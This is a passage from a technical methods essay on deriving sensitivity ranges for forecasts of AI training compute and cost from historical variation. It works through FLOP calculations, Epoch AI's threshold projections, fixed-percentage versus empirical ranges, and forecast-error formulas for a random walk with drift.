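# Setting sensitivity ranges for AI compute and training-cost forecasts from historical variation

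## Inputs, ranges and growth rates in a compute forecast

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Models trained with more compute tend to score better on benchmarks, and some laws set thresholds based on it. The EU AI Act, for example, uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that pose "systemic risks". Forecasters therefore try to estimate how much compute the largest training runs will use in the coming years, and what those runs will cost.

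A compute forecast depends on a handful of uncertain inputs. A sensitivity analysis shows how much each one matters: the forecaster moves one input at a time from a low value to a high value and records how much the forecast changes. The wider an input's range, the more important it will look, so the choice of low and high values can determine the result. Past variation in each input is a better basis for that choice than a guess.

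### From dollars to FLOP

For a single training run, the forecast is a product of four terms:

training compute = hardware spending × price-performance × utilisation × run duration

Hardware spending is the purchase cost of the computing cluster. Price-performance is the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys, in FLOP per second per dollar. Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the training run achieves. Memory bottlenecks and network delays keep real runs well below the peak, and *Estimation*, a methods guide from the research institute Epoch AI, gives 30–50% as the usual figure for large runs. Run duration is the length of the run in seconds.

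Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives enough inputs for a worked example. The leading clusters at the start of 2025 cost about $3 billion. An Nvidia H100, the standard training chip of that period, cost $24,000–48,000 with its share of servers and networking, and had a peak speed of 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At $34,000 a chip, close to the geometric mean of that range, $3 billion buys about 88,000 chips with a combined peak speed of 8.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. Price-performance is then 2.9 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second per dollar. At 40% utilisation the cluster delivers 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, so over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, it performs about 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This total is plausible, since xAI used a cluster that cost an estimated $4 billion to train Grok-3, the first model in Epoch AI's dataset with an estimate above 10²⁶ FLOP.

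"Spending" has to mean the hardware's purchase price here. Many published training costs are amortised, so they include only the part of that price that corresponds to the value the hardware loses during the run. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the hardware behind GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, against an amortised cost of $40 million including energy. Putting the $40 million into the formula would give a twentieth of the right answer. At the paper's depreciation rate of 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, new hardware loses about 9% of its value in a 100-day run. The $3 billion cluster in the example would therefore have an amortised hardware cost of roughly $265 million.

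FLOP counts alone understate progress because researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computation. Algorithmic efficiency describes how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the training compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had fallen by a factor of 44 by 2019.

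Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute in the largest runs grew 300,000-fold and efficiency on the AlexNet measure grew 25-fold. Hernandez and Brown multiplied these to estimate that effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold, though they described this estimate as more speculative than the rest of their paper. In the $3 billion example, a threefold efficiency gain would turn 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute into 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute.

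The efficiency term is harder to determine than the hardware terms. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) treats effective compute as a relative measure, defined only against a chosen model and performance test. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines the efficiency gain as a function of compute, so a new training method may reduce the compute needed by a larger factor in a big run than in a small one. If it does, a single efficiency multiplier is correct at only one scale.

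### Growth multipliers, logarithms and units

Since the inputs multiply, their growth rates do too. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) multiplies yearly growth of 1.5x in compute per dollar, 2.5x in investment and 3x in algorithmic efficiency to get 11.25x a year for effective compute, which it rounds down to 10x. The paper adds that the uncertainty in each factor also compounds, so the true rate could be much larger or smaller.

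Logarithms turn these products into sums, which shows how much each input contributes. Epoch AI split the growth of training compute since 2018 into chip speed (1.41x a year), number of chips (1.69x) and training time (1.53x). Multiplied together, these give 3.65x a year, an increase of 265%, whereas the separate increases of 41%, 69% and 53% sum to only 163%. Their base-10 logarithms, 0.149, 0.228 and 0.185, sum to 0.562, the logarithm of 3.65. The number of chips therefore accounts for about two fifths of the growth, training time for a third and chip speed for a little over a quarter. A direct fit to training compute gave 4.17x a year; the product of the parts is lower because different models lack data on different inputs. Epoch AI left utilisation out of the split because it found only a slight upward trend of 1.1x a year in 22 models.

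On a logarithmic scale, forecasts of double and half the actual value are also equally large errors, whereas in percentages the first is 100% too high and the second 50% too low. Growth at a constant percentage rate becomes a straight line on this scale, so a forecaster can fit it with ordinary linear regression.

Authors quote growth in three units. The growth multiplier, g, is the factor by which a quantity multiplies in a year. Its base-10 logarithm is the growth in orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, an order of magnitude being a factor of ten. The doubling time in years is 0.301 divided by that logarithm. The dashboard Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives several trends in all three:

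| Trend | Growth multiplier | OOM a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5x | 0.7 | 5.2 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5x | 0.40 | 9 months |
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49x | 0.17 | 1.7 years |

Growth measured in orders of magnitude (OOM) adds across years. Growth of 0.7 OOM per year, a factor of about 5, comes to 1.4 OOM over two years, a factor of about 25.

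### What a sensitivity range is, and what it resembles

A sensitivity range is the range over which a forecaster varies one input to see how much the forecast changes. It has no probability attached unless the forecaster chose its low and high values with one in mind. People often confuse it with a trend's confidence interval, a prediction interval or a scenario, and their widths can differ greatly for the same input.

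A trend's confidence interval measures uncertainty about the average past growth rate, given the data and the fitted model. Cottier and colleagues fitted a log-linear trend to the amortised costs of 41 frontier models and found growth of 2.4x a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0x to 2.9x. Compounded over three years, that is growth of 14x, with an interval of 8x to 24x. But the trend explained only 58% of the variation in the logarithm of cost, so individual models lay well above and below the line. The interval does not include that scatter, and data on more models would narrow the interval even if the scatter stayed the same.

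A prediction interval is a range expected to contain a future value with a stated probability. In *Prediction Intervals*, Chatfield (1998) insisted on distinguishing it from a confidence interval, which concerns a fixed but unknown quantity, because a future value is still random when the forecast is made. A prediction interval therefore has to include the scatter around the trend as well as the uncertainty about the trend itself. It usually widens with the horizon as errors accumulate, by an amount calculated from the formulas for forecast error. Chatfield also reported that prediction intervals tend to be too narrow in practice. Models fit the past better than they forecast the future, because the forecaster may have picked the wrong model and because conditions change.

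Forecasters can backtest a method by using only earlier data to predict a known past outcome, then measuring the error. When Epoch AI backtested its forecast of the number of large models released in 2024, the extrapolation from data up to 2022 missed by an average of 5 models across four compute thresholds, and the extrapolation from data up to 2019 missed by an average of 8.5.

A scenario describes one possible future and may change several inputs together. In the conservative scenario of Epoch AI's forecast, disappointing progress limits investment in the largest cluster to $30 billion in 2030. That investment is $200 billion in the median scenario and $1 trillion in the aggressive one, and the number of models also differs between scenarios. Epoch AI does not state probabilities for the scenarios. Its 80% intervals within each scenario cover only the inputs that the scenarios do not vary,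 such as price-performance and run duration.

A forecaster can take the ends of a sensitivity range from several kinds of source, but a comparison between inputs is fair only if all the ranges come from the same kind. In its sensitivity analysis, Epoch AI used scenario values for some inputs and 10th and 90th percentiles for others. It found that hardware efficiency and training time mattered little compared with investment, and attributed this to the width of the ranges, which spanned a factor of 3–10 for those two inputs and about 300 for investment in 2030. (The published 2030 scenario values, $30 billion and $1 trillion, are only a factor of 33 apart, though that is still far more than 10.) Investment may well be the more uncertain input, but part of the gap comes from comparing deliberately extreme scenarios with percentiles.

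### One input at a time

In a one-at-a-time analysis, the forecaster varies one input and holds the others at their central values. *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026), a review of methods for valuing investments, describes this as the simplest and most common form of sensitivity analysis. It produces a swing for each input, which is the forecast at the input's high value divided by the forecast at its low value, with the ratio inverted if it is below one.

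We can reuse the example of the $3 billion run, which has a central forecast of 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI gives ranges of 20–60% for utilisation and $24,000–48,000 for the price of a chip.

| Input | Low value | High value | Forecast at low value (FLOP) | Forecast at high value (FLOP) | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 20% | 60% | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 4.5 × 10²⁶ | 3.0 |
| Price per chip | $24,000 | $48,000 | 4.3 × 10²⁶ | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 2.0 |

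A higher price means fewer chips, so the ratio for price is 0.5, which inverts to 2.0. Utilisation, with a swing of 3.0, appears to matter more. That swing comes from a range of 20–60%, which reflects the spread in historical data. If the forecaster instead uses the 30–50% that Epoch AI gives as typical of large distributed runs, the swing for utilisation drops to 1.7 and chip price ranks first, even though the run itself has not changed.

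Analysts usually draw sensitivity results as a tornado chart, a stack of horizontal bars with the longest on top. In *A Primer on Spreadsheet Analytics* (2008), the analyst picks each input's low and high values by "managerial judgment". Some analysts instead move every input up and down by the same percentage, which ignores how much each has varied in the past.

In a pure product, the swing of an input equals its high value divided by its low value (or the reverse), whatever the central values of the other inputs. For a growth rate, this ratio compounds with every year of the forecast. Epoch AI allowed chip performance to grow at 1.3x to 1.6x a year, which gives a swing of 1.2 after one year and 2.8 after five. The ranking of inputs by swing may therefore differ between next year's forecast and a forecast for 2030.

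A tornado chart uses only two values per input, so it cannot show a curved response between them. It also holds the other inputs fixed, which hides any link between inputs. Epoch AI noted that high investment might draw more effort into better hardware, and that faster hardware progress might shorten training runs, but it modelled neither effect.

### When the trend itself changes

Ranges taken from past data assume that the future will resemble the past in some respect. One strict version of this assumption is stationarity. Duke University's *Stationarity and differencing* defines a series as stationary when its mean, variance and autocorrelation (its correlation with its own earlier values) stay constant over time, so a plot of it looks roughly horizontal. Training compute that grows 5x every year is not stationary because its mean keeps rising. Almost all other inputs to a compute forecast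 are also non-stationary.

That failure is easy to fix. The forecaster takes logarithms, then either subtracts a fitted line or uses the year-to-year changes. MathWorks, which makes statistical software, recommends subtracting a line if the series returns to a fixed trend after a shock, and using the changes if the trend itself shifts unpredictably. If the growth rate and the scatter have stayed steady, the resulting series is stationary and past variation is a reasonable guide to future variation.

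From here on, "non-stationary trend" means only the harder case, a trend whose growth rate or variability changes over time. A structural break is a date at which the growth rate, level or variability shifts. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of newly sold AI chips grew roughly 6x in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5x a year since 2024. Two years at the older rate would multiply that computing power by 36, and two years at the newer rate by about 6. The price-performance of AI chips stayed almost flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, so growth in few individual quarters matched the average of 1.49x a year.

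Results depend on the estimation window, the period of past data used to calculate the growth rate and its variation. In Epoch AI's breakdown of compute growth, chip speed grew 1.4x a year in data from 2018 onwards and 1.6x a year in data from 2017 onwards. Starting the window one year earlier therefore nearly doubles a five-year projection of chip speed.

Some breaks in a trend can be foreseen. Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models had grown about 1.4x a year since 2020, and gave economic reasons not to run training for longer than about nine months. On the current trend, developers would reach that limit around 2027 (90% confidence interval: 2025 to 2029). If training time then stopped growing while chip speed and chip numbers kept growing at their past rates of 1.41x and 1.69x a year, training compute would grow 2.4x a year instead of 3.65x, unless developers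 bought more chips to make up the difference.

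## Fixed percentages compared with historical ranges

A forecaster can set sensitivity ranges without data by moving every input up and down by the same percentage, such as 10%. In a model that multiplies its inputs, the resulting swings depend on whether the forecaster varies an input's level, its growth multiplier or its logarithmic growth rate, not on how uncertain the input is.

### What ±10% does in a product model

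Changing hardware spending, price-performance, utilisation or run duration by 10% changes the compute forecast by 10% in the same direction, so a ±10% range always produces a swing of 1.1 ÷ 0.9 = 1.22. In the example of the $3 billion training run, Epoch AI's ranges produced a swing of 3.0 for utilisation and 2.0 for chip price. With ±10% ranges, utilisation would run from 36% to 44% and chip price from $30,600 to $37,400, and both swings would be 1.22.

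Forecasts several years ahead usually vary growth rates instead. Changing an annual growth multiplier g to 1.1g and 0.9g makes the high forecast 1.22 times the low one after one year, 2.23 times after four years and 7.4 times after ten. These ratios are the same for fast and slow trends because g cancels. A tornado chart that varies both levels and growth rates by 10% will therefore always rank the growth rates above the levels if the forecast runs for more than a year.

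Changing the annual growth factor by 10% also affects the doubling time of a slow trend much more than that of a fast one. For hardware that improves 1.33x a year, ±10% gives a range of 1.20x to 1.46x, or doubling times from 3.9 years down to 1.8 years. For algorithmic efficiency that improves 3x a year, the range is 2.7x to 3.3x, and the doubling time only falls from 8.4 months to 7.0 months.

Forecasters who work in orders of magnitude may vary the logarithmic growth rate by 10%. The swing after T years is g^(0.2T), so it is larger for faster trends. Others may vary the yearly percentage increase, which is 140% for growth of 2.4x. The table applies all four conventions to three trends over four years. Spending grows 2.4x a year, the rate Cottier and colleagues found for amortised training costs. Price-performance grows 1.33x a year, between the 1.3x that Epoch AI projects and an earlier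 estimate of 1.4x. Algorithmic efficiency grows 3x a year, as Genewein and colleagues assume.

| What the forecaster varies by ±10% | Swing for spending (2.4x a year) | Swing for price-performance (1.33x) | Swing for algorithmic efficiency (3x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| Growth multiplier | 2.23 | 2.23 | 2.23 |
| Yearly percentage increase | 1.60 | 1.22 | 1.71 |
| Logarithmic growth rate | 2.01 | 1.26 | 2.41 |

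The bottom row puts algorithms first, spending second and hardware last only because that is the order of their growth rates. It is the row most likely to mislead, since the ranking looks like a finding. A quantity that tripled every year for a decade would get the same swing of 2.41 as one whose yearly growth alternated between 1.5x and 6x.

Published ranges for the same trends differ far more in width. Epoch AI's range for chip performance, 1.3–1.6x a year, gives a swing of 2.3 over four years, close to the result for ±10%. Cottier and colleagues' 90% confidence interval for cost growth, 2.0–2.9x a year, gives a swing of 4.4 over the same period. For algorithmic progress, Epoch AI cites existing estimates of between 1.8x and 5.3x a year, a swing of 75. The comparison is rough because these ranges are of different kinds, but that alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 2.3 and 75.

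### Where the ranges in one forecast came from

Epoch AI's 2025 projection of model counts sets a range for each of its six inputs, and these ranges have mixed origins. The projection covers notable models, which are state of the art, highly cited or otherwise historically important. Multiplying investment in the largest cluster, hardware price-performance and run duration gives the training compute of each year's largest run. The historical distribution of training compute determines how far below the largest run the other models fall. Epoch AI reshapes this distribution so that it contains a chosen number of models "near the frontier", meaning those with more than 10% of the largest run's compute. It then draws as many models from the distribution as the year's total number of notable models and counts those above a threshold.

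In the median scenario the number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP rises from 10 by 2026 to 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. The conservative scenario has 61 such models by 2030 and the aggressive scenario has 528. These are the ranges behind the results:

| Input | Low and high values | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in the largest cluster, 2030 | $30 billion to $1 trillion | Clusters under construction (low); judgement and a power-supply check (high) |
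| Notable models a year, 2030 | 68 to 310 | Two different fits to the historical count |
| Models near the frontier, 2030 | 3 to 56 | Historical median (low); a share chosen to match a staff forecast (high) |
| Growth in chip performance and price | 1.3–1.6x and 1.0–1.2x a year | Historical trends, with an allowance for lower-precision arithmetic |
| Run duration, from 100 days | No growth, or 31% a year up to about nine months | Judgement about competition (low); historical trend and an economic limit (high) |
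| Distribution of compute across models | Shape in 2017, shape in 2010 | Two historical years with very different shapes |

The range for the total number of models is based entirely on historical data, yet its high value is 4.6 times its low value. The median of 162 assumes that the 18% yearly growth since 2010 continues. For the low value, Epoch AI fitted a straight line that adds three or four models each year. This line matched the data for 2010–2024 slightly better than exponential growth did, but exponential growth fitted better when Epoch AI extended the data back to 2000. The high value assumes that the slight fall in the count since 2021 is only a reporting lag and that the 25% yearly growth of 2010–2021 continues. The width of the range therefore reflects different assumptions about the shape of the trend and the years used to estimate it, more than scatter around any one trend.

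The range for the number of models near the frontier relies less on historical data. The low value of 3 is the historical median, and the middle value of 11 assumes that growth continues at 11% a year. The high value of 56 is 18% of the 310 models in the aggressive scenario. Epoch AI chose 18% mainly to agree with an earlier forecast by its staff. In July 2024, their average 90th-percentile estimate was 25 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026.

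The investment range relies more on plans and judgement than the other ranges do. Its low end assumes that developers finish clusters already under construction, on the order of $10 billion each, and that investment then levels off at $30 billion. The high end assumes that investors expect widespread automation and that developers build infrastructure faster than usual.

Epoch AI then checked whether the power supply could support these values. It added up the projected FLOP of all notable models in a year, calculated how many leading chips, running continuously, it would take to perform them in a year, and multiplied by the power per chip. The first draft of the scenarios needed too much power in 2030, so Epoch AI cut that year's investment from about $300 billion to $200 billion in the median scenario and from about $2 trillion to $1 trillion in the aggressive one. Training would still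 need around 50 GW in the median scenario and 700 GW in the aggressive one, whereas Epoch AI expects a total of about 100 GW for all AI uses. The cuts narrowed the investment range from a factor of 67 to a factor of 33.

The median is also below the historical trend. Epoch AI describes the median scenario as a continuation of past growth in investment, which it puts at about 3x a year. At that rate, $3 billion at the start of 2025 would grow to $243 billion after four years and $729 billion after five. The $200 billion assumed for 2030 implies growth of only about 2.3x a year.

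As a final check, 13 staff members estimated the median and the 10th and 90th percentiles for investment in 2028 and for the number of models near the frontier in 2027. The scenarios roughly matched their average answers. Because the staff work at the institute that produced the scenarios, this is weaker evidence than a match with an outside forecast or a later outcome.

### What the sensitivity test measured

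Epoch AI varied one input at a time and measured the relative change in the number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP. The distribution of compute and the total number of models affected the result throughout, while investment had a smaller but still significant effect. The number of models near the frontier had a large effect at first but almost none by 2030.

The 10²⁶ FLOP threshold explains that last result. At the start of 2025 a leading run used roughly 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as in the earlier example. Any model above the threshold had more than a tenth of that compute and so counted as near the frontier, which meant that changing the size of the near-frontier group changed the forecast. By 2030 a $200 billion cluster would perform about 1.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, if price-performance grew 1.3x a year and run duration 1.13x. Models near the frontier would then start at 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 140 times the threshold.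 Most of the models that the reshaping moves into that group would have exceeded the threshold anyway, so the count barely changes. With a threshold of 10²⁸ FLOP, the same input would have strongly affected the forecast for longer.

The model multiplies investment, hardware and run duration together, so their ranking depends only on how wide their ranges are. Investment ranked first because its reported range spanned a factor of 300, compared with 3–10 for hardware and run duration. The published scenario values for investment differ by a factor of 33. With that range, investment still ranks first, but by a much smaller margin.

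The width of an input's range matters less when the inputs being compared affect the forecast in different ways. The range for the total number of models spanned only a factor of 4.6, yet it changed the number of models above the compute threshold more than the range for investment did. Doubling the total roughly doubles the number above a threshold that the frontier passed long ago, whereas doubling investment raises each model's compute by 0.3 orders of magnitude and adds only the models that this moves past the threshold.

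Epoch AI's backtest extrapolated training compute directly, with average errors of 5 models at two years and 8.5 at five. Epoch AI treats this result as some assurance that its predictions to 2030 are roughly right, since the five-year test used only data from before large language models such as GPT-3. Because the backtest did not derive compute from investment, price-performance and duration, its errors would have been the same whether the investment range spanned a factor of 33 or 300.

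### How other forecasters set their ranges

Epoch AI used another mixture of sources for its Direct Approach model, an interactive forecast of when training runs will have enough effective compute for AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. It took some of the model's ranges from studies of past trends and others from polls of its own researchers. In July 2023 it replaced a polled range for algorithmic progress, 0.35–0.75 OOM a year, with an estimate from the history of computer vision. After a revision that October, the 80% range was 0.244–0.775 OOM a year. The researchers' judgement had produced the narrower range. Over four years, the ends of the polled range differ by a factor of 40, and those of the historical range by a factor of 133.

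The October revision also changed the range for growth in investment. The old 80% range, 34–91% a year, followed the trend for the very largest training runs. Epoch AI decided that the trend for all significant runs in its dataset was a sounder basis and raised the range to 146–246% a year, which does not overlap with the old one. As growth multipliers, the ranges are 1.34–1.91x and 2.46–3.46x, and their four-year swings (the high outcome divided by the low one) are 4.1 and 3.9. A sensitivity analysis would therefore have given investment growth almost the same importance before and after the revision, although the central projection of spending after four years rose about elevenfold. Each range covered the uncertainty within one set of models but not the uncertainty about which set to use. The appendix to the model still lists the older values, so anyone who rebuilds the forecast from it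 will get the slower growth.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, also forecast how many models will exceed compute thresholds, but they start from the world's total AI compute, assign part of it to training, and divide that part among models of different sizes. They based the range for one input, the allocation gradient, on historical data. They fitted the gradient to each year from 2017 to 2023 and found values spread fairly evenly between 0.9 and 1.1, so the range is empirical even though it looks like a conventional ±10%. At 0.9, models ten times as large receive 8 times as much compute in total, and at 1.1 they receive 12.6 times as much.

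Kumar and Manning extended the range for the largest model's share of a year's training compute below its historical minimum. Past shares lay between 0.10 and 0.50, excluding 2018, when a single model's share was about 0.78. They lowered the bottom of the range to 0.05 because small shares strongly affect the forecast. In their worked example, a share of 0.05 allows about 56 models in each size class, and a share of 0.50 allows about 5. Extending the range is a reasonable precaution, but part of this input's measured importance then comes from the extension.

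They set the growth rate by judgement. Historical data gave 6.3x a year and a published forecast gave 3.4x, and they gave the forecast three times the weight to reach 4.1x. They acknowledge that the weighting is subjective and show results for other weightings. With equal weights, the median number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 rises from 165 to 195. They add random variation around 4.1x with a standard deviation of 0.5, which implies a 90% range of about 3.3x to 4.9x. The historical rate of 6.3x is far above that range. When they applied their method to 2020–2023, their 90% intervals contained every observed count, but they had also used data from those years to set the ranges, so the check is weaker than a true backtest.

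Kumar and Manning's growth rate of 3.4x a year comes from Dean (2025), *Compute Forecast*, which was written for AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Dean gives that rate for the leading AI company, whose share of the world's AI compute he expects to grow. He projects only 2.25x a year for the world's total. Kumar and Manning applied the company's rate to AI workloads as a whole, so their growth estimate is higher than the source supports.

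Dean built the 2.25x from two point estimates: chip efficiency growing 1.35x a year, in line with the historical trend, and chip production growing 1.65x a year. The production estimate combines suppliers' plans with his own judgement about how far they will exceed those plans and how much harder new chips will be to make. He describes his confidence in words, such as "Uncertain but informed", and gives no low or high value for either growth rate. A reader could build a range from the figures he cites. Capacity for advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, the two bottlenecks in production, expanded about 2.5x in 2024, and suppliers planned or expected growth of about 1.6x a year after that. Over three years, growth at the higher rate would produce 3.8 times as much as growth at the lower rate, compared with 1.8 times for a growth multiplier varied by ±10%.

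*Measured from the feed* (Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues, 2026), a study of the environmental footprint of AI video generation, uses a more consistent method. It gives each uncertain input a probability distribution and varies one input at a time across its distribution, with the others held at their medians. It compares inputs by the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the result. For greenhouse-gas emissions in 2026, the carbon intensity of the electricity grid produced 12 times as much spread as the number of videos. Changing each input by ±10% would have produced much more similar spreads, because generating videos accounts for about two thirds of emissions and most of the footprint is proportional to carbon intensity. Using the same percentiles for every input avoids the mixture of scenarios and intervals that complicates Epoch AI's ranking. However, the distributions still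 need evidence, and Coignion and colleagues had only a few published training runs from which to estimate the energy use of training.

### When a fixed percentage is useful

A fixed percentage is a good way to test how a model works. *Sensitivity Analysis Versus Uncertainty Analysis in Health Economic Decision Making* (2012), a conference abstract, distinguishes sensitivity analysis, which concerns confidence in a model, from uncertainty analysis, which concerns confidence in its output when the parameters are uncertain. Varying every level by ±10% is sensitivity analysis in this sense. In a pure product, each input must give a swing of 1.22 (1.1 ÷ 0.9), so any other result points to a mistake or to an input that does not affect the output proportionally.

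Testing each input with both a fixed percentage and its historical range separates how strongly the forecast responds to the input from how widely the input has varied. A single tornado chart combines the two. Suppose, for illustration, that the number of models above a threshold grows with the 0.4 power of investment and in direct proportion to the total number of models. A ±10% test gives a swing, the ratio of the high forecast to the low one, of 1.08 for investment and 1.22 for the total, so the forecast responds less strongly to investment. Applying the same exponents to the historical ranges gives a swing of 4.1 for a 33-fold range in investment and 4.6 for a 4.6-fold range in the total. For inputs that act through thresholds or limits, the exponent changes along the range, so the forecaster has to run the model at the historical low and high values.

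Fixed percentages also make studies easier to compare. Two forecasters with different datasets will usually derive different historical ranges, and the Direct Approach revision shows that even one institute's ranges can change within a year. If both forecasters vary the same inputs by ±10%, any difference in their swings comes from their models. They need to use the same form of each input, because ±10% on a growth multiplier and ±10% on a logarithmic growth rate give different results. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, call for independent tests of influential compute-based forecasts, including transparent sensitivity analyses. Publishing the swings for a fixed percentage alongside the historical ranges and their sources would make such tests easier.

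Some inputs have too little history to give a reliable range. Kumar and Manning often had only six yearly values to work from, and a new kind of chip or training method may have none. In these cases, a forecaster can vary the input by ±10%, or by a wider figure such as ±50%, to see whether it could matter at all. If the forecast hardly changes even at ±50%, collecting more data on that input is a low priority. If it changes a lot, the forecaster needs a range from comparable technologies or expert judgement before ranking the input against the others.

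## How to calculate a range from a historical series

To replace a fixed percentage, the forecaster needs a repeatable way to turn a past series into a low and a high value. The steps, in order, are:

1. Fix the quantity and its definition. Purchase price and amortised cost are different series, and so are the compute of the largest run and the average of the ten largest. If the definition changes partway through, the jump will look like real variation.
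2. Take the base-10 logarithm of every value.
3. Choose the estimation window, normally the longest stretch over which growth and its variability look steady.
4. Measure the variation inside that window.
5. Scale the variation to the forecast horizon.
6. Choose a coverage level, such as 90%, and use it for every input.
7. Backtest the range against outcomes that the method has not seen.

The width of the range usually depends most on which measure of variation is used and how it is scaled to the forecast horizon. In the example below, four common measures applied to one series give ranges that differ by a factor of more than 100.

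### Four measures of variation

An illustrative series has 15 yearly values for training compute. Its 14 yearly changes, in orders of magnitude (OOM), are 0.90, 0.60, 1.10, 0.45, 0.85, 1.00, 0.30, 0.50, 0.70, 0.40, 0.95, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.90. They average 0.70, or 5x a year, and their standard deviation is 0.25. The forecaster wants a 90% range for compute four years after the last value.

The last column of the table multiplies each standard deviation by 1.645, the 90% multiplier for a normal distribution, and converts the result to a factor. A factor of 2.4 either way means a range from the central forecast divided by 2.4 to the central forecast times 2.4. The swing from the bottom of the range to the top is the square of that factor.

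| Measure | Question it answers | Standard deviation | Factor either way after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty of the fitted slope | How precise is the estimate of average past growth? | 0.014 OOM a year | 1.2 |
| Scatter around the fitted line | How far from the trend did single years lie? | 0.23 OOM | 2.4 |
| Spread of growth across rolling four-year windows | How much did growth differ between past spans as long as the forecast? | 0.39 OOM | 4.4 |
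| Past forecast errors, four years ahead | How wrong would this method have been? | 0.68 OOM | 13 |

The swings run from 1.5 for the slope to about 170 for the forecast errors.

An ordinary regression estimates the slope as growth of 4.7x a year, with a 90% interval of roughly 4.5x to 5.0x. That interval is too narrow even for describing past growth, because the usual formula assumes that each year's distance from the line is independent of the previous year's, but this series stays above its line for five years in a row.

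Scatter around the trend line shows how far a single value, such as one model's compute, might be from the trend at a date within the data. It does not account for growth speeding up or slowing down after the data end.

The rolling windows fit the forecaster's question more closely. The series has 11 overlapping four-year spans. Compute grew by 1.9 OOM in the slowest (3.0x a year) and 3.4 OOM in the fastest (7.1x a year).

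To calculate the errors that past forecasts would have had, the forecaster starts at the sixth value, averages the five changes before it, projects four years ahead and records the error, then moves forward a year and repeats. This series allows six such forecasts. The largest error came just after a period of fast growth, when the method projected 3.2 OOM of growth and compute grew by only 1.9, so the forecast was 20 times too high. These errors are larger than a forecaster using all 14 changes should expect, because an average of five changes is a poor estimate of the trend.

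### Why residuals give ranges that are too narrow

In-sample residuals are the distances between the data and a line fitted to those same data. Regression picks the line that makes these distances as small as possible, so the residuals understate the random scatter. They also leave out errors in the estimated trend and in the choice of model. *Empirical prediction intervals revisited* (Lee and Scholtes, 2013) therefore recommends building ranges from out-of-sample errors, which include all three.

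Their procedure generalises the backtest above. The forecaster slides a window of fixed length along the series, makes a forecast at the chosen horizon from each position, and collects the errors. The low and high values are the current forecast plus quantiles of those errors, such as the 10th and 90th percentiles for an 80% range. The window length must stay fixed because, if it grew as data accumulated, trends would be estimated less accurately in early forecasts than in later ones, and the pooled errors would not represent either group.

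Lee and Scholtes used simulated series of 120 observations to compare ranges based on past forecast errors with the standard ranges, which are derived from the fitted model's own formulas. When they added a constant bias to the forecasts, nominal 80% ranges from the formulas contained only 59% of outcomes one step ahead, while ranges from past errors contained 79%. In another experiment, the true series was a random walk but the forecaster fitted a model that returns to a mean. Ten steps ahead, ranges from the formulas contained 67% of outcomes and ranges from past errors contained 73%.

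Using past errors therefore only partly solves the problem. For one strongly autocorrelated series, the coverage of both methods fell to about 74% at ten steps ahead even when the model was right, because 120 observations were too few to estimate its parameters well. Lee and Scholtes judged their ranges fairly reliable up to ten steps ahead for samples above 120. A yearly series for AI compute has perhaps 15 values, so the forecaster needs some theory about how errors grow.

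### Errors in a random walk with drift

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) models the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year, the logarithm changes by a constant drift μ plus a random shock, and the shocks are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation K. The same algebra works for the logarithm of any growing quantity.

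After τ years the series has moved by μτ plus the sum of τ shocks. The forecaster does not know μ and estimates it as the average of the last m changes. The error in a forecast τ years ahead therefore has two parts:

forecast error = τ × (true drift − estimated drift) + sum of τ future shocks

The variance of each shock is K², so τ independent shocks have a total variance of K²τ. An average of m changes has a variance of K²/m. Multiplying the drift error by τ multiplies its variance by τ², which gives K²τ²/m. The future shocks are independent of the past ones that affected the estimate, so the two variances add:

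error variance = K²(τ + τ²/m)

In the illustrative series, K = 0.25 OOM, m = 14 and τ = 4. The variance is 0.0625 × (4 + 16/14) = 0.321, so the standard deviation is 0.567 OOM. Multiplying by 1.645 gives 0.933 OOM, so the 90% range extends a factor of about 8.6 above and below the central forecast. The central forecast is growth of about 630x, so the range is about 74x to 5,400x.

This calculation treats K as known, although the forecaster estimated it from 14 changes. Student's t distribution with m − 1 = 13 degrees of freedom corrects for that. It raises the multiplier from 1.645 to 1.77 and widens the range to a factor of about 10 either way.

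If the forecaster had instead used a slope interval of 4x–6x a year as the range, four years of compounding would give 256x to 1,296x, which is only a factor of 2.25 either side of the geometric midpoint. This interval reflects the τ²/m term but omits the future shocks, which make up 78% of the variance in this example. The τ²/m term's share grows with the horizon, and the two terms are equal when the forecast is as long as the estimation window.

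The estimated drift also depends only on the first and last values in the window, because the changes between them add up to the total rise. An unusual last value therefore distorts both the level the forecast starts from and its trend. If the last value of the illustrative series were 0.3 OOM too high, the four-year forecast would be 0.39 OOM too high.

### A series that returns to its trend line

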